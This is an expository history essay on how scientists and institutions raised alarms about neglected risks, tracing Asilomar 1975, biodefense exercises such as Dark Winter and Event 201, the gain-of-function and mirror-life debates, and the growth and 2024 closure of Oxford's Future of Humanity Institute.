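In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to suspend the kinds of recombinant DNA experiments that seemed most dangerous until an international meeting could discuss them.

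The meeting opened on 24 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) describes a gathering of about 150 people, mostly American scientists, with representatives of companies and government agencies and 16 journalists. The organisers also invited four non-scientists, including the lawyer Alexander Capron. Capron recalled in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that their job was to tell the scientists how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped and hurt people.

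The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of changing human genes off the agenda. According to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), the organisers knew that many participants worried about weapons, but they expected the subject to cause alarm. They said they left it out because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered it. The Soviet Union had signed that treaty but was planning secret weapons work with recombinant DNA, and three Soviet scientists attended the meeting. The treaty was a poor reason for ignoring the subject because it had no system of inspections, although discussing weapons at the meeting would probably not have stopped a secret Soviet programme.

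Historians have found the meeting less orderly than its reputation. In *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, calls it "incredibly messy and human", with Nobel laureates on both sides. He thinks the scientists began to set guidelines only after the lawyers had brought up liability. Lederberg, who was there, argued against firm rules because he feared they would become law.

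The participants agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They ruled out a few experiments for the time being, such as copying genes from the most dangerous germs.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) based its June 1976 guidelines on this statement and required the researchers it funded to follow them. Congress considered more than a dozen bills to regulate the work but passed none. NIH began relaxing the rules in 1979, as experiments continued without the feared accidents.

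### Did the scientists narrow the question to keep control?

The main historical criticism is that the scientists kept control of their research by discussing only its safety. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), wrote that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends" of genetic engineering. Gieryn would probably call this boundary work in defence of autonomy. Molecular biologists were the obvious experts on whether a bacterium could escape from a flask, but had no special claim to decide whether people should redesign living things. Capron recalled in a story carried by Michigan Public (2025) that danger prompted the meeting but most of the excitement in the room was about the research ahead.

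The organisers' defenders accept that the agenda was narrow and think it had to be. In 2000 Capron brought many of the original leaders back to Asilomar, together with historians, officials and ethicists. They agreed that the 1975 meeting had succeeded only because the organisers had limited it to safety. Concerns about safety had stopped the research, and experiments could help resolve them. Four days of argument about the ethics of altering humans would probably have produced no rules.

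This is a good defence of the choice of topics but a weaker defence of the choice of participants. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months and asked a panel of residents to review them. The residents questioned experts on both sides and recommended letting the work go ahead with some extra precautions, so non-scientists could evidently handle the safety question without banning the research.

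### The Johns Hopkins centre

Asilomar was a single meeting that researchers called to discuss their own experiments. The physicians who warned about bioterrorism in the 1990s wanted the government to prepare for attacks by other people. That preparation would take years of spending, so the physicians needed a permanent organisation.

D. A. Henderson founded the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Studies in 1998. In February 1999 the center held a national symposium in Arlington, Virginia, for about 950 people, including doctors, public health officials and members of the military and intelligence agencies. The co-sponsors included the federal health department and the Infectious Diseases Society of America. The symposium was meant partly to persuade officials, but officials also helped present the problem. The health secretary, Donna Shalala, and the White House's counterterrorism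 coordinator, Richard Clarke, contributed papers.

The talks appeared that summer in *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, a journal published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Two were fictional accounts of attacks. Thomas Inglesby described an anthrax attack, and Tara O'Toole described a smallpox outbreak that starts at a university and spreads out of control. O'Toole and Inglesby later helped turn a smallpox story into an exercise for politicians.

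### Dark Winter

The Dark Winter exercise took place at Andrews Air Force Base on 22 and 23 June 2001. *Dark Winter*, a page by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, lists four hosts: the centre itself, under an earlier name; the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank; the ANSER Institute for Homeland Security; and an institute for preventing terrorism founded in memory of the Oklahoma City bombing.

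In the exercise scripted in the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001), former senior officials played the members of the National Security Council, and working journalists played the press. Sam Nunn, who had chaired the Senate's armed services committee, played the president, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. The players met three times to cover thirteen days of the crisis. They learned what was happening from briefings, memos, newspaper summaries and video news clips.

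In the story, terrorists had secretly released smallpox in shopping centres in three states, infecting about 3,000 people. The country had about 12 million usable doses of vaccine. By the end, the disease had spread to 25 states and 15 other countries, and the players were arguing about quarantines and who should get the remaining vaccine.

The scenario depended heavily on the assumption that each infected person would infect ten others. The designers based this number on the European outbreaks they thought were most similar. In Yugoslavia in 1972, for example, one patient had infected 38 people. But other researchers who studied the historical record soon estimated lower averages. CDC modellers thought about three or fewer was more realistic, and a British team estimated between 3.5 and 6.

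The difference compounds with each round of infection. At the designers' rate of ten new infections per case, an uncontrolled outbreak grows from 3,000 first cases to 30,000, then 300,000, then 3 million. If each person infects three others, the same three rounds lead to 81,000 cases. The players saw a worst-case forecast of 3 million cases and a million deaths.

A month later Nunn told a House hearing that the country's "lack of preparation is a real emergency". The attacks of 11 September followed, and then letters containing anthrax spores killed five people. Soon after the attacks, Vice President Dick Cheney watched videotapes of Dark Winter and asked for a briefing, according to Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh's medical magazine. In November the health secretary made Henderson head of a new office of public health preparedness, and the government ordered another 155 million doses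 of smallpox vaccine.

It is hard to tell how much of this the exercise caused. The government had already ordered 40 million doses in 2000, and a real anthrax attack would have frightened any administration. Dark Winter probably affected what officials bought more than whether they acted, since the letters contained anthrax but the largest early purchase was for smallpox. The centre also had people ready to advise the government and, in Henderson's case, to join it.

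### Was the threat inflated?

Milton Leitenberg, an arms control researcher at the University of Maryland, was the most persistent critic of such scenarios. The US Army War College published his monograph *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005). The Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006) quotes his charge that for a decade people had "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" the risk. Leitenberg pointed out that the government had appropriated almost $30 billion within four years with virtually no analysis of the threat. He also argued that the spending diverted public health workers from other diseases and expanded research on dangerous germs, which spread the knowledge needed to make weapons.

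Dark Winter's designers had a reply to the first charge. *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) described the exercise as a way to examine the problems that senior officials would face in an attack. Such an exercise assumes an attack, just as a fire drill assumes a fire, and this one usefully exposed confusion over vaccine and quarantine. But a sensible budget depends on how likely an attack is as well as how bad it would be. The exercise offered no evidence about likelihood, which officials could easily forget after watching the fictional president lose control of an epidemic.

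Politicians claimed more than the evidence supported. Senator Bill Frist, the majority leader and a physician, called bioterrorism "the greatest existential threat we have in the world today", according to a review of Leitenberg's work in Issues in Science and Technology. In 2008 a congressional commission predicted that terrorists were more likely than not to use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013, and more likely to use a biological weapon than a nuclear one. No large biological attack followed. Leitenberg had criticised the run of alarming reports in autumn 2008.

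Leitenberg may also have been too confident. Security Debrief, a blog on homeland security, disputed his remark that "four guys in a cave" would never make biological weapons from scratch. He was probably right about such a group, but the FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. That supports Leitenberg's worry about expanding such research, but it also shows that an attacker need not start from scratch. Evidence that the estimates were too high does not by itself prove his claim that the exaggeration was deliberate, since Dark Winter's designers published their assumptions and gave reasons for them.

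Some of the money was useful even without an attack. The US government supported the development of a safer smallpox vaccine for its stockpile, and doctors used it against mpox, a related disease, during the 2022 outbreak.

### Event 201

Most of the centre's leaders moved to the University of Pittsburgh's medical system in 2003, and the group rejoined Johns Hopkins under its present name in 2017. It continued to run exercises, including Event 201, held in New York on 18 October 2019 with the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. The exercise simulated a pandemic of a fictional coronavirus that spread from bats to pigs to people and killed 65 million in eighteen months. The players, who included the head of China's disease control agency and a former deputy director of the CIA, discussed, among other things, how to combat false information during a pandemic.

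Covid-19 appeared in China about two months later. People online soon claimed that the exercise had predicted the pandemic or that its hosts had planned it. On 24 January 2020 the centre said that it had not made a prediction and did not expect the new virus to kill 65 million people. Later that year a widely shared conspiracy film, *Plandemic: Indoctornation*, made Event 201 a central part of its case.

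The coincidence is less surprising than it looks, because coronaviruses had already caused two dangerous outbreaks, SARS and MERS, and anyone writing a realistic scenario had good reason to choose one. But the exercise also had famous hosts, powerful players and convincing fake news broadcasts. Features like these had impressed officials in 2001, but now they helped the conspiracy theorists, because clips from the exercise looked incriminating to people who already distrusted Bill Gates.

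### Two groups of experts on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most of it is harmless, but in 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn which mutations might make the virus dangerous to people. Critics feared that the laboratories might start a pandemic.

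The dispute resumed in the summer of 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories and the discovery of forgotten vials of smallpox. At the same time, NIH told 11 of the 23 original members of the government's biosecurity advisory board that it no longer needed them. They included some of the board's most outspoken experts, as the Avian Flu Diary's *Updating The Cambridge Working Group* (2014) noted. One of them, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, joined a new group that met at Harvard.

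In a statement published on 14 July 2014, the Cambridge Working Group asked scientists to curtail experiments that might create pandemic viruses until there was a quantitative and credible assessment of their risks and benefits. The group suggested "a modern version of the Asilomar process" as a starting point. Inglesby and the Stanford microbiologist David Relman were founding members.

Within two weeks virologists had formed Scientists for Science. In their statement, they called research on dangerous germs essential and said that scientists could do it safely, according to the Avian Flu Diary's *Scientists For Science* (2014). They also described the benefits as hard to predict and slow to accumulate, and therefore hard to weigh accurately against the risks. Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a German group critical of genetic engineering, complained that this was vague and gave no new reason for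 the disputed experiments. The virologists had a point about basic research, but they could not use an unpredictable benefit to show that a particular experiment was worth its risk.

Both groups published lists of distinguished signatories, and a few scientists signed both statements. An official could not settle the matter by checking credentials, because each side could reasonably claim the relevant expertise. The virologists knew more about how the work was done, while the other side had more people who studied epidemics and public health.

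The argument became more useful when researchers estimated the risk. Late in 2014 Inglesby and the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch used past laboratory infections to estimate that each year of such work in one high-security laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic. Multiplying by the possible death toll gave between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths for each year of work. Fouchier instead based his estimate on the precautions in his own laboratory, such as vaccinating staff and isolating anyone exposed, and calculated that an accidental pandemic would happen less than once in 33 billion years. The estimates differ mostly because the two sides disagreed about whether a well-run laboratory should be judged by the accident record of others. Fouchier's figure also requires great confidence that his precautions would not fail at the same time.

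In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked the National Academies to hold symposia as part of a review. White House and NIH officials gave the Academies their charge in the opening session of the first symposium, according to the agenda in the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research*. Critics of the experiments therefore got an official hearing and the assessment they had asked for. At the second symposium, in March 2016, the risk researcher Charles Haas said that nobody had established what level of risk was acceptable, according to the National Academies' *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016). More data could narrow the risk estimates but couldn't determine what level was acceptable.

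In December 2017 the health department introduced case-by-case reviews and NIH ended the funding pause. Only a handful of projects went through the new process. After covid-19, the possibility that the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan made the subject partisan. In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. His order set aside detailed advice from ten years of expert meetings, and the deadline passed without a replacement.

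### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things have a handedness, or chirality. Like a left and a right hand, the two forms have the same parts but cannot take each other's place. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Chemists at Purdue University pointed out the possible danger in 1992, but their warning drew little attention because nobody was close to making a mirror organism.

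In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told Ornes, "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool." He recalled that the meeting had no immunologist or infectious disease specialist.

The warning about mirror life came through Open Philanthropy, a foundation associated with effective altruism. It had been studying catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and in 2019 it began funding biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt at MIT. Esvelt became alarmed about mirror life and explained his reasoning to Relman over dinner in February 2022, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman asked immunologists and ecologists, who could not reassure him. More scientists joined through 2023 and 2024 and tried to disprove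 the idea. They included Glass and Kate Adamala, who had shared a grant to work towards mirror cells.

### The paper in *Science*

The result was a paper by 38 scientists in December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, wrote that most of them had been sceptical at first. Their argument has several steps:

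- Chemists can make longer and longer mirror molecules, while biologists are learning to build ordinary cells from non-living parts. Someone who combined the two could make a mirror bacterium, though probably not for at least a decade.
- It could feed on nutrients that have no handedness, as some ordinary bacteria can, and engineers could enable it to use common sugars.
- Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might respond weakly. Bacteria often leak through the gut and skin, and mirror ones might then multiply unchecked.
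- Viruses that kill bacteria could not infect them, and many predators might be unable to digest them, so they could spread through soil and water.

The paper therefore recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, because others could remove them. It also recommended that funders refuse such projects and that governments consider controls on the last steps towards a mirror cell, such as making a complete mirror genome. It supported continued work on mirror molecules for drugs and on most synthetic cells.

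Each step in the argument seems plausible, but most extrapolate from separate molecules to a whole organism that nobody has tested. A proper test would require creating that organism, which is what those raising the concern want to prevent. Scientists can still check parts of the argument by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules or, as the Institut Pasteur suggests, by putting ordinary bacteria in mirror nutrients.

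Before publication, the mirror-life scientists briefed the White House, the United Nations and the British and Singaporean governments. Dark Winter's organisers had also sought out officials, but the mirror-life group had the unusual advantage that some of its members had wanted to build the organism, so nobody could easily dismiss them as outsiders who disliked the field.

### A series of meetings with one sponsor

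Advocates set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund to support discussions of the risk. Its funders included Open Philanthropy, the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison, and the Packard, Moore and Sloan foundations. The fund and Open Philanthropy had paid for some of the authors' work on the paper, as disclosed in its acknowledgements.

The fund and the Institut Pasteur organised the first conference, held at the institute in Paris on 12 and 13 June 2025. According to the institute, its president, Yasmine Belkaid, was an author of the *Science* paper and one of the fund's advisers. A public symposium was followed by closed workshops for nearly a hundred experts, who concluded that mirror organisms should not be created. The University of Manchester hosted another conference in September, and the organisers planned one in Singapore.

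At the end of September the National Academies held a workshop in Washington that the fund had requested and contracted them to run. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the published record, lists remarks by individuals and does not claim a consensus. Although the fund paid for the workshop, the programme evidently included doubters. One participant thought it was too early to identify measures to reduce the risk, and another said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking.

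Three days later Arizona State University and the University of Nevada, Reno, held a workshop with money from an NIH grant and the fund. More than 125 people attended, according to *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), a commentary published by the University of Kent. The organisers chose to discuss how to govern the science instead of whether anyone should ever do it. Guston's old centre at Arizona State had taken much the same approach to nanotechnology.

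Within four months, these meetings linked the warning to several respected institutions. Counting each meeting as a separate endorsement would overstate the support, because the same fund was involved in most of them and many of the same people spoke. However, the meetings did include critics and specialists who had been absent in 2019.

Official bodies responded quickly. UNESCO recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Sloan Foundation said it would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that progress was making mirror life easier to create. ECOticias reported that they also called for a global forum to work out rules. None of this binds a laboratory that has other funding.

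### The dissent

Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, who makes mirror molecules, published the most detailed objection in *Nature*. Zhu (2025) agreed that nobody should create dangerous organisms but thought the prospect was too distant to justify limits on basic research. His group had needed nearly four years to make a mirror protein of about 470 amino acids, and had been trying since 2016 to make a simplified mirror ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins. Nobody could yet build even an ordinary self-replicating cell from ready-made biological parts. Because a mirror cell would be much harder to build, he proposed waiting until someone had built an ordinary one before deciding on restrictions.

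The practical disagreement is mostly about ribosomes. Zhu wants a mirror ribosome because it could make drugs faster. Adamala told Ornes that once someone had one, making a mirror organism from there would be fairly straightforward. Zhu's checkpoint would leave enough time only if he is right about how hard the remaining steps are and governments act promptly once scientists reach it. Sebastian Oehm, another author of the *Science* paper, thinks the line should be well short of the final step, so that crossing it slightly does no harm. Such a rule would hurt Zhu's research, but Oehm also has a stake because he co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins.

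Other critics doubt the danger itself. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus in "Mirror life is a very, very bad idea" that short mirror proteins had provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He added that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness and should still work. One possible reply in defense of the *Science* paper is that doctors could not give antibiotics to every wild animal and plant. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas put mirror life at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, but also wanted more study.

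Advocates of a ban on creating mirror bacteria have had an easier task than critics of gain-of-function research. Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* reported no known remaining efforts to make the bacteria, so a ban would end almost no one's career. Agreement is harder to reach on mirror ribosomes, because scientists could lose years of work.

### Asilomar fifty years later

In February 2025, two months after the *Science* paper, about 300 invited people met at Asilomar for the anniversary of the 1975 conference. The organisers responded to the old criticism by widening the agenda. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, in Rice Magazine, lists biological weapons, artificial intelligence and synthetic cells among the five themes. The guests included artists, social scientists and 60 younger "next-generation leaders". By then, Asilomar had become a model for other fields, including AI, whose researchers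 had met there in 2017.

The wider agenda made it harder to reach a decision. A participant wrote in the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025) that there could never be a single focused debate like the one in 1975. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, the meeting produced a collection of "entreaties" instead of one statement, and each needed the support of only 10 per cent of attendees. One of the entreaties concerned mirror life.

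Inf'OGM, a French publication critical of genetic engineering, still objected that the meeting was closed and that many participants worked on the technologies under discussion. In 1975 the participants had stopped their own experiments and needed rules before they could restart, and NIH was ready to write them. The 2025 participants were under no such pressure, and no single agency was waiting for their advice.

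## Housing a research centre in a university

Most conference speakers go back to jobs that have little to do with the conference's subject. Anyone who wants to study a neglected danger full time needs an employer. Bostrom found one in 2005, when the University of Oxford agreed to house his Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) for an initial three years. The institute stayed for nineteen years, but it could seldom hire or raise money in the last three or four.

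### What each side gets

A university's name helps a centre with journalists, donors and officials who can't judge its research. The university can also appoint people as research fellows or professors, which lets them work on an odd subject without giving up an academic career, and some of its students may enter the field. FHI used all these advantages. Eight of its researchers were invited to speak to the British parliament, according to its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). In 2018 it began paying for doctoral students, who came from subjects as different as law, engineering and zoology.

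In return, the centre and its staff have to follow the university's rules, including those on travel, data and personal conduct. The centre hires through the university's panels and at its pay rates. The university usually keeps part of each grant as overheads, to pay for buildings and administration. Colleagues expect the centre to publish in peer-reviewed journals.

A centre also usually has no legal existence of its own. The university employs its staff and holds its money, so a director with millions of pounds in grants may still need a department's permission to fill a post. FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which later gave the faculty a great deal of power over it.

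### The James Martin gift

Most of the public evidence about FHI comes from people who worked there. Anders Sandberg, who joined in January 2006 and wrote the final report, warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. The journalist Tom Ough interviewed former staff for a magazine article, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, and a longer book chapter, *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025). The university answered Ough's detailed questions with a three-sentence statement.

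By 2003 Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in the philosophy faculty. Another philosopher, Julian Savulescu, told him that James Martin wanted to fund research on the future at Oxford. Martin had made a fortune in information technology and written more than 100 books. FHI staff liked to say that the university had seated Bostrom and Martin together at a dinner for donors, though Ough found that Bostrom could no longer remember which dinner happened when. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history.

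FHI received a small share of Martin's gift, £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, through the new school the gift had created. It would probably have struggled to find funding elsewhere. Sandberg notes that academic funders prefer subjects with prestige, a track record and a clear home in one discipline, and FHI's subject had none of these. Lederberg had also needed a patron, but he was about to win a Nobel Prize when he started, while Bostrom was a junior researcher. Martin's interest meant that Bostrom's idea did not have to go through the committees that would normally have judged it.

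### Papers that paid the bills

At first FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Its first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was part of a European Union programme on the ethics of human enhancement, for which FHI studied ways of improving memory and thinking. The researchers planned to do the work the grant required and keep some time for the questions they cared about more.

Enhancement was a convenient subject. Bostrom and Sandberg were interested in it anyway, as transhumanists who hoped to use technology to improve human bodies and minds. Medical ethicists were already debating it, so philosophers outside FHI could understand what the papers were about. Sandberg recalls strong pressure in these years to produce work that was "academically legible". This pressure also affected hiring, because faculty members from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels and had to understand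 candidates' work.

The institute published enough to give a faculty that judged people by publications little reason to complain. Between November 2005 and July 2007 it counted 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, 5 books, and 20 reprints and translations. If the director and three researchers wrote all the journal papers, each averaged one every two months, but associates probably wrote some of them. The reprints were not new research.

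Sandberg admits that FHI's staff may have written a fair amount of this work to satisfy grants. He quotes an online commenter from the time who complained that FHI had to "chase academic funding pots" because it had so little unrestricted money. The commenter feared that private donors would then notice the less relevant work and decide not to give. From 2013 to 2016 FHI also took £0.9 million from the insurer Amlin to study whether insurers who rely on the same catastrophe models might fail together.

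Some papers were both respectable and relevant. In 2005 Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark published a short article in *Nature* about events that could destroy a planet, such as a collapse of empty space into a different state. Our survival so far is poor evidence that such events are rare, since nobody would be left to notice one, so they used the Earth's age instead. If something often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe. The Earth formed rather late, so frequent destruction is unlikely, and they calculated that it happens less than once in a billion years.

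A later paper by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg dealt with reports that a particle accelerator was safe. They asked what a tiny estimate of risk is worth if the argument behind it might contain a mistake. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such reports has a serious flaw, and the risk when a report is flawed is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. The same objection applies to Fouchier's estimate of one accidental pandemic in 33 billion years. A philosopher, a physicist or a regulator could check this reasoning without an opinion on the future of humanity.

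### FHI's conferences

In 2008 FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risk, and Oxford University Press published a book on the subject, edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. The book covered asteroids, nuclear war, totalitarian government and nanotechnology. Artificial intelligence was one of several topics at the conference, and the self-taught Yudkowsky spoke there. FHI put AI risk beside dangers that scientists already accepted in its programme, much as Foresight had put Drexler's talks among those of protein chemists in 1989.

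The next edition of the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, cited Yudkowsky's chapter in the book. A textbook author can cite a chapter from a university press much more comfortably than a blog post or a page on Yudkowsky's own institute's website, although all of them might contain the same argument.

FHI held its first conference specifically on AI, the Winter Intelligence Conference, in January 2011. One speaker was Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded DeepMind. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI kept growing. The organisers gave guests an early draft of what became *Superintelligence*, which let him get criticism from people trying to build the machines he was writing about.

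The second Winter Intelligence gathering, in December 2012, took place alongside AGI-12, that year's meeting of researchers who wanted to create artificial general intelligence. Such a machine would have the range of abilities a person has. Many AI researchers thought the goal was unrealistic, so the group stood to gain almost as much credibility from an Oxford venue as FHI did. FHI, Bostrom's institute, had been using Oxford's name for seven years and could now share it with others. Its own conference on the impacts of such machines followed immediately, which made it easy for AGI-12 attendees to stay and hear from people worried about the risks.

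In September 2013 FHI hosted a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Russell gave the keynote, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett attended. Sandberg credits much of the success of the AI conferences to Vincent Müller, a philosopher who joined through another programme paid for by Martin's school. Russell soon became the best-known AI researcher to warn about losing control of the technology. The conference may have encouraged him, but his textbook had already discussed the danger. FHI members later attended other groups' meetings, including the 2015 one in Puerto Rico.

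This record looks better than that of the Singularity Summit, where advocates supplied most of a programme that carried Stanford's name. FHI's organisers worked at the host university all year, so they could invite visitors to seminars, write papers with them or offer them posts. Frickel and Gross think a movement needs this kind of sustained contact. Drexler joined in 2011, years after America's nanotechnologists had shut him out, and stayed until the institute closed.

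### Outgrowing the faculty

*Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and became a bestseller, and grants followed. FHI researchers won $1.8 million in 2015 from a grant programme funded by Elon Musk, and the European Research Council gave about €2 million for a project on precaution and uncertainty. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 donation was ten times what Martin's school had provided in FHI's first six years, and was then the largest in the philosophy faculty's history.

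Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff, along with interns and visitors. A programme let young researchers spend two years there, and a team led by the political scientist Allan Dafoe studied how governments and companies should manage AI. Ough writes that FHI had become larger than the faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

FHI's earlier academic funders had demanded papers, which also pleased the faculty. The new donors, who shared Bostrom's aims, did not, and he wanted to spare his researchers such demands. The researchers had no teaching duties and felt less and less pressure to publish in journals. Niel Bowerman, assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world".

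The faculty still had to do much of the paperwork. Staff at FHI joked about a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it had taken to get one small grant into their account after the donor and the university had both approved it. Sandberg says FHI found it almost impossible to hire senior people from outside philosophy. The university scolded FHI staff for using Gmail and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, and the faculty had to pay the bill.

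None of this is serious misconduct, and large organisations often have similar quarrels. But FHI was asking a philosophy faculty to run something like a medium-sized research company, which would have been hard even if everyone had got along. Several staff told Ough that relations got worse after Chris Timpson became the faculty's chair in 2018. Timpson declined to comment. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

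### The freeze

In 2020 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) lost permission to hire staff or raise funds. In its closing statement, FHI says that the faculty imposed the freeze. Ough attributes it to the university, dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and says that it eased occasionally after negotiation. Many universities restricted hiring that year because of the pandemic, but that would not explain a ban on fundraising or a freeze that lasted for years.

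Much of Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million stayed unspent. Jan Kulveit, who had led a successful project to forecast the spread of covid-19, wanted to extend it to the whole world and was offered a grant. He planned to use part of the grant to pay outside software engineers, but the university found this too complicated to approve in time, so the extension never happened. Dafoe's team, by then FHI's largest, left Oxford in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

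FHI asked Open Philanthropy to argue for more autonomy on its behalf to the university's vice-chancellor. According to the staff, the appeal was badly received. This was understandable, because if a university loosened its rules at the request of an institute's largest donor, people might reasonably wonder who controlled the research. The appeal also bypassed the philosophers whose cooperation FHI needed every week.

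In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created the programme for young researchers, resigned in a letter to Bostrom that he also shared with colleagues. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Someone else passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom called it "a bit of a facepalm" and thought it had set FHI back by about a year.

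That year FHI moved to an office building that it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes a movement to find the most effective ways to do good. FHI was intellectually closer to its new neighbours than to the philosophers. Some of the neighbours had a nap room, but university rules barred FHI staff from using it. By June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size. Many of its allies were hoping for money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company collapsed that autumn.

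### The Bostrom email

On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for an email he had written in 1996, as a 23-year-old student. He had sent it to the Extropians, a mailing list for people enthusiastic about future technology. As an example of a blunt statement that he liked and thought true, he wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people. He then used a racial slur to describe how most people would hear that statement. Émile Torres, a former supporter of Bostrom's ideas who had become a leading critic, had found the email, and Bostrom wanted to publish it before Torres did.

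In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom called the email disgusting and said that it did not represent his views "then or now". That claim is hard to reconcile with the email's text, which Cherwell's *Philosophy don apologises for racist email* quoted at length. In the apology, he also wrote that unequal access to schooling, food and health care causes some differences in ability between groups. He declined to say whether genes contribute too, saying it was not his area of expertise. Torres and other critics thought the two documents showed that eugenics lay behind concern for the far future. Some FHI staff also disliked the apology.

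The university told Cherwell, a student newspaper, that it condemned the views in Bostrom's email and was investigating. The faculty's board rejected the views and the language on 13 January. A black student of philosophy and classics said that the department seemed to be protecting Bostrom more than its black students. But the university suspended Bostrom and barred him from contacting his colleagues. When they asked what would happen to FHI, they learned that this was a matter for its director, Bostrom, whom they could not talk to.

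The investigation ended in August. According to an extract that Bostrom added to his apology, the university told him, "we do not consider you to be a racist," and accepted that he was sincere. He went back to work. Within a few months, the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff.

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher there, had learned of the closure in March from a university technician who had come about his computer.

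### Why did Oxford close it?

In a statement printed in the Oxford Times, the university said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It acknowledged the institute's contribution and said it expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. In an account that Oxford has not contradicted, Bostrom says the university gave him a more specific reason, that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI, and told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure.

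The dates support part of this. The freeze began more than two years before anyone outside the mailing list was discussing the email, so the email cannot have started the decline, though it may have lost FHI whatever goodwill it still had. Sandberg also supports the university, perhaps more than he intended, by listing the faculty's limited hiring capacity among the reasons so much of the £13.3 million went unspent.

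Every former FHI employee whom Ough interviewed believed that the university had meant the freeze and similar measures to stifle the institute. Senior staff had discussed moving FHI to the physics department, and suspected the philosophers of sabotaging the plan. One former member wondered if other academics were jealous. These people saw events up close and may be right, but they had also discussed their grievances with one another for years. No published document shows what the faculty wanted.

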